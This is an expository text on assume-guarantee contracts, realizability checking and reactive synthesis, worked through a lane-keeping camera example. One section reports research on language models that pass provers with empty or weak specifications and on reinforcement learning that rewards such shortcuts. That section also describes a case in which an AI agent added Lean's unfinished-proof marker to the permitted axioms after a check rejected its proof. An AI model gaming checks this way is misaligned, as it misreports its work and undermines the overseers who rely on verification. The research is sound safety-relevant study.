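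A smoke test can fail to prove "false" because the assumptions are consistent, or because the prover ran out of time or didn't try a step that the contradiction depends on. In the rounding example at x = 0.25, if the report is 0.5k, the error bound requires k to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The prover finds the contradiction only if it uses the fact that k is a whole number. Modern solvers handle this case easily, but they can't handle every combination of multiplication, whole numbers and statements about all values.

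A model finder searches for concrete values that satisfy all the assumptions, and anyone can check the result by substitution. For example, x = 0 and e = 0 satisfy both the rounding assumption and the error bound, so the two can hold together. If the search fails, the assumptions may still be consistent, because the tool may have looked at too few cases. Alloy, for instance, considers at most three objects of each basic type unless the user asks for more. It makes sense to search for both a model and a proof of "false", since finding either one settles whether the assumptions are consistent.

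*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software repositories, uses AI agents to look for contradictions in its specifications. An agent can prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that two specifications conflict, and the prover checks the proof. During development, agents showed that two requirements for the same function in a Base64 decoder contradicted each other. In a key-value store, three specifications applied to every way of comparing keys, including comparisons that don't define a sensible order, so no implementation could satisfy them. The benchmark's developers corrected both problems.

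### Contracts written by language models

Programmers increasingly ask language models to write contracts as well as code, and usually count a result as a success if the prover accepts it. A model that writes a precondition that can never hold, or a postcondition that is always true, passes this test without proving anything useful.

The largest direct measurement comes from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*. They ran four workflows and five models on 762 programming tasks for Verus, a prover for Rust, and Verus accepted 7,081 files that contained the required function. For each file, they had Verus try to prove that the precondition was always false and, separately, that the postcondition was always true. It succeeded for about 0.1% and 1.4% of the files, respectively. Both figures are lower bounds, because Verus may fail to prove either property even when it holds.

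Incomplete contracts were much more common than empty ones. Wang and colleagues tested the accepted files on concrete inputs and outputs, and 23.6% failed at least one case. They also compared each contract with a reference contract, and Verus proved the two equivalent for only 46.8% of the files. One generated contract, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but did not require it to be in the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

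Overly strong preconditions matter most for assume-guarantee proofs, since a precondition is an assumption about the caller. Wang and colleagues used Verus to try to prove that each generated precondition accepts every input that the reference accepts. At least one proof in the comparison with the reference failed for 3,765 files, and this one failed for 16.2% of those. Some of these preconditions probably assume more than the task allows, but a failed proof doesn't confirm that, and the reference could also be wrong.

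Models also make the opposite mistake and write preconditions that are too weak. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for Lean, a model ignored all the stated restrictions on the input and wrote the precondition "True". In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), two models left out a promise about the input that was needed to prove the output correct. An overly weak precondition makes the proof harder rather than vacuous. Weak postconditions are more dangerous. One *Verus-SpecGym* task asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor, but a model required only that the two numbers were not both even, which allows the pair 3 and 6.

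Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, report a much higher rate of missing postconditions. They reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and a tool then translates it into Python. They ran this method ten times with Claude Opus 4.7 on each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. On two other benchmarks, about 90% of the accepted programs had none.

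The method accounts for most of this. The example in its prompt has no postcondition and contains expected test results that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues describe the problem as a defect of the success measure rather than of the method. Their check also examines only the program's text, so it can detect a postcondition that is missing or doesn't refer to the separate specification, but it can't determine whether a postcondition is adequate.

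The 94.7% and the 1.4% don't conflict, because the workflows that Wang and colleagues tested had to produce contracts, while the published method didn't require postconditions. Workflow design also matters when contracts are required. With the same model (GPT-4o) and examples in the prompt, they found always-true postconditions in 12.6% of the files from AutoVerus and 0.4% of those from StarVerus. AutoVerus was originally built to prove contracts that people supply, and Wang and colleagues had adapted it to write its own.

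People also write faulty specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with 161 specifications written by people. They judged 80 of them wrong, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. The benchmark scores a model's specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to the human one. Specifications that are impossible to satisfy are all equivalent, so when the human one is impossible, a model can earn full marks by writing another impossible one.

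An equivalence proof can also succeed when both versions contain the same ordinary mistake. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that one reviewer examined its 300 test problems and found errors in 21. In 9 of these, the specification was wrong even though Lean had verified that two versions of the postcondition agreed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and found machine-checked evidence of 398 defects. That total combines impossible assumptions, false theorems and unsound axioms. Several versions share problems, so 398 out of 10,000 is not an error rate.

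Most of this evidence concerns short exercises in which one function has one contract. We can infer little from it about how often a language model would write conflicting assumptions for a camera, a controller and a braking system, where each contract might look reasonable on its own.

### When passing the prover earns the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the reward is the prover's verdict, proving an easy contract earns as much as proving a useful one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes some training tasks with weak specifications. One task, "Cowbell Packing", required only that the answer was not negative, so a function that always returned the same number earned the full reward. In other tasks, the prompt accidentally included a helper function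 that already solved the problem, and the model called it. These examples show that training can reward a model that hasn't solved the problem itself, but they don't show how often this happens.

The incentive is stronger when the model writes the contract itself. *SpecRL* (2026), a training method for Dafny specifications, gives no reward for a precondition of "false", a postcondition of "true", or any statement that adds an assumption to the proof. Without this rule, an empty contract that verifies can score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and the model may learn to write empty contracts. A filter that searched only for those words would miss the precondition "|e| ≤ 0.1 and e ≥ 0.2", which no value of e satisfies, so the reward also needs a smoke test.

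In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an audit runs before the prover and rejects any answer that changes the specification or assumes what it was supposed to prove. Under these rules, training raised the share of verified programs from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny tasks held out of training. This is encouraging evidence that a model can improve without those two shortcuts. The audit holds the specification fixed, so the result doesn't show whether the specification was good.

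Audits can also miss assumptions. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a large Lean project in which AI agents wrote proofs and an automatic check listed the axioms behind each main theorem. The check couldn't detect assumptions an agent wrote into the theorem as conditions, so other checks and human mathematicians had to look for those. Once, after the check rejected an unfinished proof, an agent added Lean's marker for unfinished proofs to the list of permitted axioms. Another audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the project then completed the proof. The project's records contain no other case of an agent loosening that list.

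## Could any component satisfy the contract?

Even when the assumptions are consistent, they may permit inputs for which no component can deliver the guarantee. For a single step, the guarantees are jointly satisfiable if **some** permitted input has an output that satisfies G, and the contract is realizable if **every** permitted input has one. Without its assumption that the two numbers differ, the earlier comparison contract is jointly satisfiable but not realizable.

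Most components in a vehicle run continuously, so they must keep producing acceptable outputs without knowing later inputs. Suppose a lamp must light exactly one step before each gust of wind. With a complete record of the gusts, anyone could work out when the lamp should have been lit. But a controller that can't predict the wind can't light the lamp at the right moments, so the contract is unrealizable.

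### Six proofs about a microwave oven

*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes an exercise in a graduate software architecture course. Six teams of four students wrote contracts for the software components of a simplified microwave oven, one for the heating element and one for the display panel. The teams had to use AGREE, a tool for assume-guarantee proofs, to derive three safety requirements for the whole oven from these contracts. All six teams succeeded, but only one had written component requirements that anyone could implement.

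One team's contract contained these two rules, where t is the cooking time left before a step and t' is the time left after it:

- While the oven is cooking, t' ≤ t − 1.
- If the keypad is enabled and nobody is pressing a digit, t' = t.

When the oven is cooking with the keypad enabled and nobody presses a digit, no value of t' satisfies both rules. AGREE already had a consistency check, which looked for at least one case in which all the guarantees hold. The contract passed this check because the rules don't conflict when, for example, the keypad is disabled.

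The safety proof assumed that the display obeyed both rules. No behaviour satisfies them when the oven is cooking with the keypad enabled and no digit pressed, so the proof didn't cover that situation, which a real oven could easily reach.

Team 6 made a similar mistake. Its display had to count down by exactly one second per step during cooking and show zero when the keypad became enabled with no digit pressed. These rules conflict unless exactly one second is left. Gacek and colleagues attribute the conflict to a missing assumption that the keypad is never enabled during cooking. Adding this assumption removes the conflict, but someone then has to show that the rest of the oven keeps the keypad disabled during cooking.

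Gacek and colleagues also warn that engineers trying to produce a system proof may change component requirements until nobody can implement them. When a system proof fails, strengthening a component's guarantee is often the quickest repair. In the lane example, a steering team that wants a tighter limit on the car's offset can require a more accurate camera. Each such change makes the system proof easier, and the proof still succeeds after the guarantee has become impossible to meet.

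### How a checker decides

To check a contract over unlimited time, Gacek and colleagues describe a component by its state s, which includes its memory and outputs. A(s, i) means the assumption permits input i in state s. The guarantee has two parts. G_I(s) means the component may start in s, and G_T(s, i, s') means it may move from s to s' on input i.

A state is viable if the component can keep responding from it forever:

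Viable(s) = for every i with A(s, i), there is an s' with G_T(s, i, s') and Viable(s')

This definition refers to itself, so Gacek and colleagues take the largest set of states that satisfies it. A contract is realizable exactly when some viable state satisfies G_I. The component can start in that state and always move to another viable one. The wind lamp fails because each move may depend on the inputs so far but not on later ones.

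They also require a component to have at least one starting state and a next state for every permitted input. This rules out implementations that restrict their own inputs, which the simplest set-based theory of contracts allows.

No program can examine infinitely many steps one at a time, so the algorithm runs two checks for n = 0, then n = 1, and so on:

- The base check looks for an acceptable starting state from which the component can respond for n steps, whatever permitted inputs arrive. If there is none, the contract is unrealizable.
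- The extend check tests whether every path of n steps that respects A and G_T, starting from any state at all, can continue for one more step on every permitted input. If the contract passes both checks, it is realizable.

The base check provides the first n steps, and the extend check adds another. The most recent n steps still form a path that respects A and G_T, so the extend check applies again and the component never gets stuck.

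The algorithm is sound, but it doesn't always finish. Gacek and colleagues give two counterexamples in which the state is a single whole number and the input doesn't matter:

- The component may start anywhere and move anywhere, except that it can't move once it is at 0. This contract is realizable, since a component can start at 1 and stay there. But for every n, some path of n steps ends at 0, so the extend check always fails.
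- The component may start at any number from 0 upwards, and must then count down by one at every step without going below 0. This is unrealizable, because every countdown runs out. But the base check succeeds for every n by starting at n, while the extend check fails because a path can end at 0.

In both cases the algorithm increases n forever.

The base check is also impractical because it alternates between "for every input" and "there is a response" at each of the n steps, and current solvers couldn't handle this even for small n. The practical version tests whether every path of n steps from an acceptable starting state can continue. This needs only one alternation, and if the test fails, the solver returns a trace that ends where the component gets stuck.

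The practical version is reliable when it reports "realizable", but it can wrongly report "unrealizable" because it counts moves that a sensible component would avoid. For example, suppose a contract allows a delivery robot to enter a dead-end corridor but requires it to keep driving forwards. A robot that stays out of the corridor could satisfy the contract forever, but the check would reject the contract because the robot is allowed to enter.

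Gacek and colleagues found no false "unrealizable" answers in their case studies, and they say that engineers can almost always rewrite a contract to avoid one. In the example where the component gets stuck at 0, the contract passes both checks at n = 1 once it also requires that the component never start at 0 or move there.

Realizability is hard to check in general. As Gacek and colleagues note, Pnueli and Rosner proved that checking requirements in linear temporal logic takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. The doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ), for example, is about 4 billion at n = 5 and has 309 digits at n = 10. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) points out that infinite data types, such as unbounded numbers, can make the problem undecidable, so no algorithm settles every case.

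### What the check found

Gacek and colleagues ran the practical version on 20 contracts from the microwave exercise and two larger projects.

| Contracts | Realizable | Unrealizable | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control system (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Infusion pump (6) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Microwave, mode control (6) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Microwave, display control (6) | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The tool gave each of its 18 definite answers in less than two seconds. The researchers confirmed every "unrealizable" result by hand and had an implementation for every contract that the tool found realizable. The tool timed out after 1,000 seconds on the display contracts of Teams 2 and 6.

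The tool didn't prove both contracts realizable for any team, but Team 2 probably wrote the implementable requirements. Its mode controller passed, and the tool couldn't settle its display contract. The paper describes a counterexample for Team 6's display, although its results table lists that contract as a timeout. In any case, at least four of the six safety proofs relied on a component that nobody could build.

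Students may make more mistakes than professionals, but the other two projects contained similar errors. The flight control system had four redundant computers and was meant for a NASA aircraft simulation. One of its components set the gain, a factor applied to the commands sent to the aircraft's actuators. Its 17 requirements included these two:

- If the computer's data link to the other computers has failed, the gain is 1.
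- If the data link has declared this component failed, the gain is 0.

A failed link might declare the component failed, and the gain would then have to be both 1 and 0. The engineers who wrote the requirements and those who translated them into logic all missed this. Gacek and colleagues propose assuming that a failed link never declares the component failed. This removes the contradiction, but broken equipment can send false reports, so discharging the assumption would require evidence about how the link fails.

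The infusion pump delivers pain medication. One formal requirement set the flow rate to zero in two of the pump's nine modes. Another set it to the "keep vein open" rate, a low flow that may be above zero, after a serious alarm. If the alarm came in one of the zero-flow modes, no rate satisfied both requirements. AGREE's consistency check had missed this as well. The original English version of the alarm requirement only capped the flow at the "keep vein open" rate, which a flow of zero satisfies, so the conflict seems to have arisen in the translation into logic.

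*Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (Katis, Gacek and Whalen, 2015) reports that the most critical of these systems already had implementations that were supposed to work, and that discovering the unrealizable contracts led to a complete revision of the formal requirements. No component can satisfy an unrealizable contract, so the existing software must have violated its contract on some permitted input. A system proof based on that contract would not have applied to the software.

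### Checking the checker

Katis, Gacek and Whalen formalised the algorithm in Coq because hand proofs of this kind often contain errors. They found several small ones. The hand proof for the practical version, for example, omitted the assumption that at least one acceptable starting state exists. If there is no such state, the claim "every path from an acceptable starting state can continue" is true only because there are no such paths, which is antecedent failure. The researchers report that the errors didn't affect the tool.

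The Coq definitions printed in the paper have a more serious problem. The extend check should apply to the assumption and guarantee of the contract under test, but the printed definition requires it to succeed for every possible assumption and guarantee. The check always fails for a guarantee that permits no moves, so the printed condition is never true. The theorem that "realizable" answers are correct is therefore vacuous as printed. The hand proof by Gacek and colleagues doesn't have this problem because it applies the check to a single contract.

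A working program is more direct evidence that a contract is realizable. If a solver proves that every permitted input has an acceptable output, it may also be possible to extract a rule for choosing that output, called a Skolem function. In *Towards Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts involving Infinite Theories*, Katis, Gacek and Whalen (2016) did this for a microwave mode controller with one assumption and nine guarantees, and obtained nested if-then-else rules for choosing the next mode.

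In later work on synthesis from proofs of realizability, Katis and colleagues built JSyn, a tool that turns such rules into C programs. They generated programs for 58 contracts, but all of these already had handwritten implementations, so the experiment shows that the method can produce programs without testing it on contracts whose realizability was in doubt. JSyn represents real numbers in floating point, so rounding or overflow could cause a generated program to violate a guarantee that the exact rule satisfies.

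### Realizability checks in Kind 2 and FRET

*Realizability Checking of Contracts with Kind 2* (Larraz and Tinelli, 2022) describes a realizability check for the model checker Kind 2. If a contract is unrealizable, the tool returns a set of conflicting guarantees and a trace that ends in a deadlock. For the first microwave contract, for example, the trace could show an oven with 30 seconds left that is still cooking at the next step, while the keypad is enabled and nobody is pressing a digit.

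Kind 2's documentation, *Contract Check*, describes two further checks. One tests whether an unrealizable contract is satisfiable, meaning that a component could meet it for some permitted sequence of inputs. The other tests whether the component's environment is realizable, because an impossible environment can also lead to a flawed system proof. The second check could expose the earlier conflict between the 0.1 m error bound and a camera that rounds to multiples of 0.5 m. A steering controller could move the car to 0.25 m, where no value the camera can report would be within the bound.

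NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in restricted English, which it translates into temporal logic. It checks their realizability with Kind 2 and other tools. If a set is unrealizable, FRET can list the minimal groups of conflicting requirements, and engineers can replay a counterexample for each group in a simulator.

FRET can also divide a large contract into parts that engineers can check separately. Mavridou and colleagues put two requirements in the same part if they share an output or internal variable, or if a chain of such overlaps connects them. They prove that if all the parts have the same assumption, and it depends only on the inputs, then the whole contract is realizable exactly when every part is.

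They illustrate the method with 12 requirements for a machine that mixes liquids, which fall into six parts. The part for one valve contains these two requirements:

- When someone presses the start button and the liquid is below level 1, the valve opens immediately.
- When someone presses the emergency button, the valve closes immediately.

If someone presses both buttons at once while the liquid is low, the valve would have to be both open and closed. No assumption in the contract rules this out, so the contract is unrealizable. An engineer can find the problem from the requirements for that valve alone.

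Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, applied FRET to a robot that helps people get dressed. They started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and reduced them to 117 distinct formal ones. In four of the six requirement categories, the realizability check found requirements that no robot could satisfy at the first moment of operation. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state.

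The check also found a direct conflict. One requirement required the robot to confirm a command immediately if there was ambiguity or risk. Two others required it to use several means of communication before confirming, one when the spoken command was incomplete and the other when background noise was overpowering. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a revision and ran the check again, but they don't report whether the revision resolved the conflict.

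The checks were incomplete in other ways. Kind 2 crashed on one group of safety requirements and timed out on two more, and several checks in another category also timed out. Ten of the 117 requirements included probabilities, which the realizability check ignored. For example, the robot had to detect potential collisions with a probability of at least 0.9, but the checker treated this as a requirement to detect all of them. A robot that detects every potential collision also satisfies the probabilistic version, so a "realizable" result would still apply to the original requirement, but an "unrealizable" result might not.

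A realizable contract may still require very little. The dressing robot must perform the dressing correctly before the task counts as complete. A robot that never completes the task satisfies this requirement, so a realizability check of that requirement alone would pass. Of the 117 requirements, 38 use the same "before" construction. Excluding a robot that does nothing would take a vacuity check or a requirement that the robot eventually finishes.

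### When the component lacks the information

The collision requirement shows a further limit of these checks. Suppose the engineers declare a potential collision as an input to the robot and its detection as an output. A robot that copies the input to the output satisfies the requirement. But a real robot has no such input and has to work out from its sensors whether a collision is about to happen.

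The same thing happens with the camera in the lane example. If the checker treats the true offset x as the input and the camera's report as the output, the guarantee |e| ≤ 0.1 is easy to satisfy because the component can report x. JSyn could generate this program. When an output has to lie between two limits, one of JSyn's rules sets it to the midpoint, and the midpoint between x − 0.1 and x + 0.1 is x. The check would pass even with an error bound of zero.

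To find out whether a camera could meet the contract, the engineers have to make the image the input and hide x from the component. For a component that uses one image at a time, the condition becomes:

For every image, there is a report r such that, for every offset x that could have produced the image, |r − x| ≤ ε.

The component must now choose r without information about which of the possible offsets is the true one. As in the earlier snow example, if two offsets produce the same image, r must be within ε of both, which is possible only if they are at most 2ε apart, or 0.2 m for ε = 0.1. A larger network or more training data can't help, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell the offsets apart.

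The best report for an image is halfway between the two most distant offsets that could have produced it. The smallest achievable error bound is therefore half the largest distance between any two offsets that share an image. If something covers the lens, for example, every offset between −0.9 and 0.9 m produces the same image. The best report is then 0, which can be wrong by 0.9 m, so no component can meet even the looser bound of 0.7 m.

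A network with memory can do better. Suppose a clear image reveals the exact offset, and snow then hides the lane markings. The network can compute how the controller has steered from its own past reports, but it can't measure the wind, which can push the car 0.1 m to either side at every step. After k steps in the snow, a steady push to the left and a steady push to the right lead to offsets 0.2k metres apart, although the network receives the same images in both cases. Reporting the midpoint limits the error to 0.1k metres.

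The network can therefore stay within the 0.1 m bound for one step of snow and within the 0.7 m bound for seven. At the eighth step, the two offsets are 1.6 m apart, so no report can be within 0.7 m of both. The contract with the looser bound becomes realizable if the engineers assume that snow never hides the markings for more than seven steps in a row and that a clear image always follows. But the camera's contract then depends on the wind limit and on the model of the car's motion, which previously mattered only to the steering team.

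Engineers can look for such conflicts without a full model of the camera by photographing the road from measured offsets in different conditions. A pair of indistinguishable photographs taken at offsets more than 2ε apart shows that no network can meet the bound from a single image. If they find no such pair, the contract may still be unrealizable, because their photographs can't cover every condition.

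With a noisy sensor, each offset can produce a range of images, and the ranges for distant offsets may overlap. If an image could have come from two offsets more than 2ε apart, no network that sees only that image can guarantee the bound. But if such images are rare, a network might still stay within the bound most of the time.

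## Can a component meet its contract by making the assumption false?

A realizability check accepts any component that always meets the contract, however it does so. Since "A implies G" holds whenever A fails, a component that can influence its surroundings may be able to meet the contract by making A fail, without ever having to satisfy G. This can happen even if A is consistent and the surroundings satisfy it whenever the component does not prevent it.

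The usual definition of realizability allows a component to meet its contract by making the assumption false. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems*, by Oca, Hermo and Bolotov, states that a contract (A, G) is realizable exactly when the formula "A implies G" is, and that formula is true whenever A is false. The step-by-step definition of Gacek and colleagues also allows this, because a state with no permitted inputs is automatically viable. A component that can always reach such a state therefore meets its contract.

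### A robot that blocks its neighbour

Reactive synthesis tools, which build a controller automatically from a contract, often find this loophole. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show what one such tool, slugs, did with two robots in a maze. The maze has two rows of three cells, with walls between the rows that let a robot change rows only in the middle column. The robots take turns, move at most one cell at a time and cannot enter an occupied cell.

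The tool controls a robot that starts in the lower right corner and must keep returning to both the upper left and the lower right corners. Another robot starts in the lower left corner. If it parked in the middle column forever, no controller could succeed, so the contract assumes that it keeps returning to the lower left and upper right corners. Under this assumption, a sensible controller can wait until the other robot has reached the upper right corner, send its robot up through the middle column to the upper left, and later bring it back in the same way.

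Slugs produced a different controller:

1. If the other robot enters the middle column, the controlled robot waits for it to continue to the upper row.
2. The controlled robot then moves to the lower left corner and stays there forever.
3. The other robot can no longer return to the lower left corner, so the assumption is false.
4. The contract holds, although the controlled robot never visits the upper left corner.

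If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle column, which also makes the assumption false.

### The same loophole in the lane

Suppose the steering contract assumes |e| ≤ 0.1 at every step and guarantees |x| ≤ 0.9. Suppose also that the network's error always exceeds 0.1 m when the car is beyond x = 0.5 m, and that the engineers include this fact in the model. A synthesis tool could then choose a controller that aims for x = 0.75 instead of the centre. The camera reports x + e, so the controller moves the car by 0.75 − (x + e), and the next offset is

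x' = 0.75 − e + w.

If the assumption holds at the first step, e and w are each at most 0.1 m in size, so x' lies between 0.55 and 0.95. The network's error exceeds 0.1 m there, so the assumption fails. Later steps cannot make "|e| ≤ 0.1 at every step" true again, so the controller has met its contract even if the car then leaves the road.

No engineer would design this controller on purpose, but an ordinary one might pass x = 0.5 while avoiding a parked car. The safety proof would not cover what happened after that.

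The loophole exists only because the model connects the error e to the car's position. If e could take any value at any position, the camera might still be accurate at 0.95 m. The assumption would then hold while the guarantee failed, so a checker would reject the controller. Removing the connection would close the loophole in the model, but the real camera would still fail beyond 0.5 m.

The basic rule for assume-guarantee proofs also gives some protection, because its second premise is that the camera satisfies A. This camera doesn't satisfy A at every position, so the premise has no valid proof. This protection is lost if the camera team establishes the bound only for |x| ≤ 0.5 and nobody proves that the controller keeps the car in that range.

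### Remedies in reactive synthesis

Much of the research on this problem uses GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1", a restricted class of requirements in temporal logic. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its central form:

(G F p1 and ... and G F pm) → (G F q1 and ... and G F qn)

Here G F p means that p happens infinitely often. In the maze, the conditions on the left are the other robot's visits to its two corners, and those on the right are the controlled robot's visits. Engineers can add rules about which moves are possible at each step. Synthesis takes effort quadratic in the number of states, which is why GR(1) is popular despite its limits.

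A simple way to close the loophole is to require the component to ensure both A and G. According to Majumdar and colleagues, an earlier method called cooperative reactive synthesis tries this first and relaxes the requirement if no component can meet it. No component can meet it in the maze, because the controlled robot can't force the other one to move. Similarly, no steering controller can make a bad camera accurate.

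Klein and Pnueli (2010) instead required the contract to be well-separated, which means that the component can never force its environment to violate the assumptions. One way to test this is to replace G with "false", as in the vacuity test, and check whether the resulting contract is realizable. A component can satisfy "A implies false" only by making A fail, so the new contract is realizable exactly when some component can do that. The vacuity test checks whether A fails on every behaviour of the model.

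Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, built tools that detect when a component can force a violation of its assumptions, show how it can do so, and find a minimal set of assumptions responsible. They evaluated the tools on 79 specifications and concluded that the problem was common. From the maze's starting position, the minimal set contains both assumptions about the other robot's corner visits. That robot could satisfy either assumption alone by going to the corner and staying there, but to satisfy both it has to keep travelling between the corners, and the controlled robot can then block it.

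People who write such specifications run into the problem too. In *Using Reactive Synthesis* (2023), Ma'ayan and Maoz followed 20 students who wrote 88 specifications for robots and traffic lights over a semester. They list specifications that aren't well-separated, along with unrealizable specifications and long running times, among the inherent issues that keep reactive synthesis from fulfilling its promise. The students had no training in formal methods, so experts may make this mistake less often.

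Requiring well-separation prevents any controller from meeting its contract by making the assumption false, but engineers may have to rewrite a contract that already has a good solution. The maze contract fails the test even though a sensible controller exists. To make it pass, the engineers would have to change the assumptions or give the other robot abilities that it may not have.

Other methods keep the contract and restrict the controller. Software engineers call a controller anomalous if it achieves its goals by preventing the environment from satisfying the assumptions. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, show how to synthesise "kind" controllers, which never block an assumption even when they could. Majumdar and colleagues require a controller to be non-conflicting, and their method looks for one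 that meets two conditions:

- On every infinite behaviour that the controller allows, G holds if A holds.
- Every finite history that the controller allows can continue in at least one way that satisfies A.

The robot parked in the lower left corner violates the second condition, because no continuation lets the other robot return there. Engineers can't simply add this condition to G, because G describes each behaviour separately, while the condition concerns which other behaviours remain possible.

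A later change to a component can make its assumption impossible to satisfy, even if the change only removes behaviours. Removing behaviours never breaks an ordinary guarantee, and the basic rule relies on this. But suppose a controller assumes that another robot will reach its goal, and lets that robot turn left or right at a junction where only the right turn leads there. If an engineer later blocks the right turn, the controller has no new behaviours, but the robot can no longer reach its goal. After such a change, the engineer has to check again that the assumption can be satisfied.

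Non-conflicting controllers also took longer to compute and needed more states. These are some of the results for mazes of different sizes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard GR(1) synthesis | Non-conflicting synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

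Every standard controller in the table blocks the other robot, so the smaller numbers are for undesirable controllers. Majumdar and colleagues also tried a version in which the other robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled one, so blocking was impossible. For the 3 × 20 maze in that version, the standard method needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds, while their method needed 6,000 states and 163 seconds. In the worst case, the number of symbolic steps grows at the same rate for both methods. The experiments that involve blocking all use variants of one maze, so they don't show how large the difference would be for other systems, such as a vehicle controller.

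A tool can also compute the assumption itself. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023), by Anand and colleagues, looks for an assumption with three properties:

- If the environment satisfies the assumption, the component can achieve its goal.
- The environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the component does.
- The assumption excludes no behaviour on which the component achieves its goal.

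The middle property prevents a component from meeting its contract by making the assumption false. Someone still has to show that the real environment satisfies the resulting assumption, as with the weakest assumptions that Păsăreanu and colleagues compute.

### When the environment is a neural network

The non-conflicting condition requires only that the environment *could* satisfy the assumption. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may be too weak. In their maze, the sensible controller leaves the other robot a way to the upper right corner but temporarily blocks its way back to the lower left. If that robot must return to the lower left to recharge before continuing, it never reaches its goal.

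A camera network creates the same difficulty. Suppose the model only bounds the error at x = 0.6 m between 0 and 0.3 m. A controller that drives to 0.6 m is non-conflicting, because an error below 0.1 m remains possible at every step. But if the fitted network's error there is always 0.3 m, the assumption still fails. The controller needs to keep the car where every error the network might make is small enough, which is a stronger condition than being non-conflicting.

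This makes falsified assumptions a practical problem even when engineers design the controller by hand. A network's error depends on the camera image, which depends on the car's position, which the controller affects. An error bound measured in the middle of the lane may be false at the edge.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, analyse this dependence for systems whose motion follows a known linear equation. They train a perception component on images taken from known states and derive two inequalities. Let d be the largest distance between the system and its training data, and E the largest perception error. If the system always stays within a radius r of the training data, the error satisfies

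E ≤ R + S·d.

R is the largest error on the training data, and S limits how fast the error grows with distance from it. The other inequality describes the controller:

d ≤ D + g·E.

D is the distance from the training data that the system would reach with perfect perception, and g is the gain, the largest displacement that errors of up to one unit can cause. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives d ≤ D + g(R + S·d). If S·g is less than 1, this rearranges to

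d ≤ (D + g·R) / (1 − S·g).

The controller has to keep the right-hand side no larger than r so that the system stays where the error bound is valid. The error is then at most (R + S·D)/(1 − S·g). The paper's theorem prints D instead of S·D, but the paper's inequalities give S·D. The printed bound is looser than necessary when S is below 1 and too small when S is above 1.

In the lane example, the original derivation limits the offset to ε + 0.2, so g = 1 and D = 0.2 for a car that starts at the centre. Suppose the training images all come from the centre of the lane, with R = 0.05 m and S = 0.5. The car then stays within 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 m of the centre, and the error within 0.3 m. The equation of motion confirms this, since an offset of 0.5 m and an error of 0.3 m lead to an offset of at most 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.5 m. The engineers need to know that the network's error grows this slowly out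 to 0.5 m, but they don't have to assume the same error bound everywhere.

With S = 0.8 the limit rises to 1.25 m, which is outside the lane, and with S = 1 there is no limit. For example, the error e = −x is zero at the centre, and its size grows by one metre for each metre the car moves away. A camera with this error always reports 0, so the controller never steers, and a steady wind that pushes the car 0.1 m per step carries it over the line on the tenth step. Dean and colleagues prove more generally, for a class of systems, that once the gain reaches 1/S, some error function with slope S prevents the controller from reliably returning the system to its target.

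They also tested the method in simulation, with images of a moving white circle and with dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. They used three perception methods, including a neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and compared their controllers with two standard designs. One treats perception errors as random noise, and the other assumes that the errors stay within a fixed bound, as the steering team does. The controllers designed with the gain condition kept the system near the training data, while the standard ones drove it away until perception failed. The fixed-bound controllers steered the system to places where they could no longer rely on the camera, even though they weren't designed to exploit a loophole.

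The main analysis treats the image as a function of the system's state alone. A low sun changes the image without moving the car, so the error at the same position can be small in the morning and large in the evening. Dean and colleagues say that many of the results extend to noise that has only a bounded effect on the perception component's output, but one would still have to show that the low sun's effect is bounded. S is also uncertain, because Dean and colleagues estimate it by sampling densely around the training data and adding a margin that depends on a further assumption about how smoothly the error varies.

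### Avoiding a circular argument

The two inequalities depend on each other, as the car's position and the camera's accuracy did in the original lane example. The printed proof assumes that the car is always within r of the training data, derives the limit on d from that assumption, and then requires the limit to be at most r. That alone doesn't rule out a car that leaves the region and immediately loses accurate perception. The step-by-step argument from the lane example rules this out, because in Dean and colleagues' model the state at each step depends only on earlier errors.

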